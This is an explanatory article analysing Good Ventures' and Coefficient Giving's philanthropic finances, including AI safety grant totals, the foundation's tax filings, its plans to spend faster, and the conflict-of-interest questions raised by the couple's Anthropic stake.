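| AI-related giving | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety grants from 2017, in the tally that probably stops before the end of 2024 | $336 million |
| 2024, broader definition | $168 million |
| 2025, broader definition | $351 million |
| Subtotal through 2025 | $855 million |
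| 2026, forecast | over $1 billion |
| Sum | over $1.86 billion |

The subtotal is a little too high if the tally already includes some 2024 grants. But the $336 million probably leaves out most early field-building, which would make the subtotal too low and could account for much of the remaining gap of about $175 million.

Even a broader definition doesn't reach $2.03 billion without 2026 money. Open Philanthropy had given very roughly $2.6 billion by the end of 2022, and the entire longtermist portfolio's 30% share of that is about $780 million. Adding AI and pandemic preparedness grants for 2024 and 2025 brings the sum to about $1.4 billion. To reach $2.03 billion by the end of 2025, catastrophic risks would have needed over $600 million of the roughly $750 million given in 2023. That would contradict Berger's statement that these grants hardly grew that year.

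Weiss-Blatt's figure is therefore plausible if it includes awards or forecasts for 2026, but far too high for what AI groups had received by the end of 2025. Based on the table, about half of it is 2026 money. Some of that won't reach recipients until 2027 or later, and Resolution's $52 million may never be paid.

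## Tax filings and the wealth behind the grants

Tax returns show how much cash Good Ventures has paid out and how much it still holds. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page of data from the foundation's Forms 990-PF. The foundation's tax year runs from July to June, and as of January 2026 the latest return on the site covered the year ending June 2024.

| Year to June, in $ millions | Assets at year end | Charitable payments | Gifts received |
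|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 27 | 0 | 29 |
| 2014 | 261 | 2 | 225 |
| 2015 | 491 | 8 | 226 |
| 2016 | 739 | 18 | 253 |
| 2017 | 1,015 | 77 | 279 |
| 2018 | 1,480 | 39 | 403 |
| 2019 | 2,114 | 106 | 552 |
| 2020 | 3,336 | 151 | 1,017 |
| 2021 | 4,384 | 168 | 270 |
| 2022 | 4,001 | 344 | 170 |
| 2023 | 5,864 | 338 | 1,911 |
| 2024 | 7,936 | 377 | 801 |

The payments include some running costs. Good Ventures Foundation's full return for the year to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists $320.9 million in grants and $16.7 million in expenses, mostly professional fees. The next year the foundation paid $357.5 million in 493 grants, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

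### A second charity called Good Ventures

The foundation's payments look very small until 2016 because another charity, called simply Good Ventures, was making most of the grants. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, describes it as a supporting organisation of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures* shows that this charity spent $497 million between 2011 and October 2018, when its assets reached zero. The foundation had paid out only $144 million by June 2018.

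Looking at the foundation alone can therefore be misleading. Its payments fell by about half in the year to June 2018, but the older charity spent $189 million in 2017, more than it spent in any other year.

Adding the two gives a rough series that includes 2014 to 2018, the years without a headline total. The older charity reported by calendar year until 2018, so the table also shows the foundation's payments by calendar year, estimated by averaging the two tax years that overlap each one.

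| Calendar year, in $ millions | Older charity's spending | Foundation's payments, estimated | Both | Reported directed giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36 | 5 | 41 | |
| 2015 | 92 | 13 | 104 | |
| 2016 | 67 | 47 | 114 | |
| 2017 | 189 | 58 | 247 | |
| 2018 | 100 | 73 | 173 | |
| 2019 | | 129 | 129 | over 200 |
| 2020 | | 160 | 160 | over 200 |
| 2021 | | 256 | 256 | over 400 |
| 2022 | | 341 | 341 | over 650 |
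| 2023 | | 358 | 358 | over 750 |

The older charity's figures are for all expenses, which can include grants it had promised but not yet paid. At the end of 2015 it owed $45.1 million, up from $2.7 million a year earlier. The amount owed is close to the $44.4 million in large grants listed in the database under January 2016, so the charity probably booked those grants in 2015. That would explain much of the difference between the $104 million in the table for 2015 and the $34.6 million in the database.

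The figures for 2017 and 2018 may be too high. The older charity was emptying its accounts, and some of the $289 million it spent in those years may have gone to another of the couple's charitable accounts instead of to outside charities.

### Why directed giving is so much larger

In 2020 Good Ventures Foundation paid up to 80% of what Open Philanthropy directed, but by 2023 its share was below half. Late payment explains only a little of the gap between grants directed and grants paid. In the year to June 2023, the foundation booked $369.4 million in grants, $48 million more than it paid. Some multi-year awards may also widen the gap, because a foundation generally doesn't book a conditional grant until the grantee meets the conditions.

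Most of the rest probably came from other sources, including donor-advised funds, Tuna and Moskovitz's personal wealth, and donors outside Good Ventures. The couple also have a company, Good Ventures LLC, which, unlike the foundation, doesn't file a public return.

At least $900 million of Good Ventures' public grants probably came from donor-advised funds or the couple's other accounts. The public grants had reached $3.2 billion by July 2024, while the foundation and the older charity had paid out about $2.1 billion by June. The foundation's debts, including grants it still owed, were only $175 million, too little to account for the difference.

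Stanford PACS says the couple has given away more than $5 billion "through their foundation, Good Ventures". That figure can only be right if "Good Ventures" includes these other accounts, or if the foundation's payments rose enormously after June 2024.

Figures from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that tracks development aid, are lower still. *Development Co‑operation Profiles* lists $203.4 million from the foundation in 2024, but this covers only international development. An earlier edition lists $211.5 million for 2022, about twice the 2021 amount after adjusting for inflation. The increase is consistent with the larger sums given to GiveWell's charities in those years.

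### From Facebook shares to a grants budget

Most of the couple's wealth originally came from Moskovitz's shares in Facebook, now Meta. He also co-founded Asana, which makes software for organising work.

The foundation's return for the year to June 2023 shows how such shares can become grant money. The foundation received $1.9 billion in gifts and sold $2 billion of publicly traded securities, which had a cost of only $235 million for tax purposes. A foundation generally takes over the donor's original cost when it receives shares as a gift, so these were probably shares Moskovitz acquired very early. Selling them let the foundation spread its money across other investments.

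However, the organisation plans its budget around "available assets" rather than the foundation's balance sheet. These assets include wealth that the donors haven't yet given to the foundation. In his review of 2023, Berger wrote that they fell by roughly half over 2022 and had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024, which would put them at about 75% of their value at the end of 2021. Much of the volatility came from Meta's share price, though Moskovitz had been gradually selling his Meta shares.

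The foundation's own assets fell by only 9% between June 2021 and June 2022. The tax returns show assets only at the end of June, so they don't include the low point at the end of 2022. Almost all of the increase to $5.9 billion by June 2023 came from new gifts, so it wasn't a sign of recovery. Such gifts can increase the foundation's assets even in a year when its donors' wealth falls.

### How the 2022 loss reached global health charities

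Berger wrote that the fall in available assets, "along with other factors", led Open Philanthropy to roughly double its cost-effectiveness bar for global health and wellbeing. As a result, a programme that needed $80 to save a year of healthy life no longer qualified.

The loss of wealth probably explains only part of this increase. For causes without clear data, Berger assumed that 1% less funding makes the next grant about 1% more cost-effective, because funders choose the best opportunities first. On that assumption, a lasting loss of 25% raises the bar by only a third (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33), while doubling it would take a loss of 50%. Open Philanthropy had also decided that extra money should favour catastrophic risks if it could find good enough grants, which would leave less for global health.

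The same logic applies to other donors' losses. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had predicted that the exchange's charitable arm, the Future Fund, would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half. It had never received money from FTX, but it suddenly faced many good projects that had no funder.

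### How much comes from other donors

In 2026, Semafor put the organisation's total giving at $7 billion and reported that most of it came from the couple's fortune.

Other donors provided 15% of the money raised or directed in 2024. If they provided the same share of that year's grants, they gave about $100 million and Good Ventures gave about $550 million. According to Coefficient Giving, the amount from other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. That leaves about $800 million of the 2025 total from Good Ventures, so its giving also grew, even though its share shrank.

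### Giving it all away, faster

Tuna and Moskovitz plan to give away almost all their wealth while they are alive. After the market fell in 2022, Berger wrote that this plan hadn't changed.

Good Ventures Foundation's tax returns show that by mid-2024 it had received about $6.1 billion in gifts and paid out $1.6 billion. American foundations must distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation distributed $338 million, well above its required minimum of about $197 million after adjustments.

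In 2026 Tuna and Moskovitz decided to spend faster. Reid wrote that the increase came mainly from their wish to do so, and that Good Ventures had "long preferred to spend faster." Coefficient Giving agreed, for the same reasons it gave for its larger GiveWell commitments.

The foundation held $7.9 billion in June 2024. At the 2026 pace of about $2 billion a year, that would last about four years without investment gains, new gifts or help from other donors, so the couple must expect to add much more money or slow their giving again by the end of the decade.

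### What is known about the Anthropic stake

One likely source of that money is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Moskovitz was among its earliest investors and a non-voting board observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The newspaper reported that the couple's stake "would be worth billions of dollars today". They had transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025, which their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name.

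In a social media post criticising Anthropic's influence on AI safety groups, Bass (2026) claimed that the stake had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion, and that the Good Ventures Foundation held it. The amount is plausible because it fits the description "billions", but no known filing or established news outlet confirms the figure or names the foundation as the holder.

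Bass also claimed that the stake was most of the foundation's portfolio. If the foundation's other assets were still worth $7.9 billion, as in June 2024, a $7.7 billion stake would be just under half of the total. The transfer took place after June 2024, so if the foundation holds the stake, its return for the year to June 2025 should include it.

Any estimate also needs a date, because Anthropic's value has changed quickly. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026) valued the pledge at nearly $80 billion, using the latest private share price (*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Pollard (2026) reported that it was worth $112 billion at the price of the stock market listing a few weeks later (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The same rise would turn a $7.7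 billion stake into one of almost $11 billion.

The listing gave the stake a public price and will make it easier to sell, but it didn't immediately turn Anthropic's paper wealth into grants. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and it's unclear whether similar limits apply to the nonprofit that holds the couple's stake. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing.

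In October 2026, Coefficient Giving promised the Against Malaria Foundation any equity it receives from its own investments in for-profit companies. By default it will pass on the equity immediately and as shares, so the charity may wait years for cash. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent by leaving neither it nor Good Ventures with a financial interest in the companies it funds. The promise doesn't appear to cover the Anthropic shares, because Tuna and Moskovitz bought those themselves.

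### Does AI wealth compromise the scrutiny of AI?

Coefficient Giving is a major funder of groups that test AI models or argue for stricter rules, which makes the Anthropic stake awkward. The technology news site TNW wrote that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies "is becoming a derivative" of what those companies are worth.

Part of the worry is that the money could be lost. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, both had a lot of their wealth in AI.

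The effect of such a crash would depend on how much of the donors' wealth is in AI companies, which isn't public. If a tenth were, they would lose 8% of their total wealth in an 80% fall. If half were, they would lose 40%, nearly as much as in 2022, and Coefficient Giving would probably have to raise its standards again or cut grants.

Bass argued that safety groups can't risk harming Anthropic because their funding depends on its success, and he described one outside evaluator as "on Anthropic's payroll". That is an exaggeration, since by his own account the money comes from donors who own Anthropic shares, not from the company. But a donor's shares could still make a grantee more cautious, even if nobody asks it to be.

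Diversification gives the foundation some protection if AI companies lose value. In June 2023, about 19% of its assets were in cash and bonds and about 41% in company shares, with most of the rest in other investments. The $7.9 billion it held in June 2024 didn't depend on the couple's Anthropic stake, unless they had already given it some of those shares. But Meta develops AI too, and some Anthropic employees told a commenter on Chen's questions that a slowdown in AI could hurt the whole economy. Another commenter thought a crash might matter less for safety work, because the risks would probably be less urgent.

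New donors would make AI safety groups less dependent on one couple, but much of the new money would also come from AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would provide about $37 billion, or only about $7 billion if their shares fell by 80%.

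An AI industry crash would at least do less damage to charities than FTX's did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes the argument that charities could keep donations from legitimately earned shares even if the industry collapsed, whereas some had to return money after FTX failed.

The couple's spokesman told the New York Times that they had moved the stake so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Moskovitz said in a statement that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down.

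This is a good answer to the charge of personal greed, and it is hard to see why someone trying to protect Anthropic's share price would say it. But the nonprofit that holds the shares will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Coefficient Giving has a policy of passing equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. Applying that policy to the couple's Anthropic stake would address this problem more directly, but it would take billions of dollars out of their future budget for other causes.
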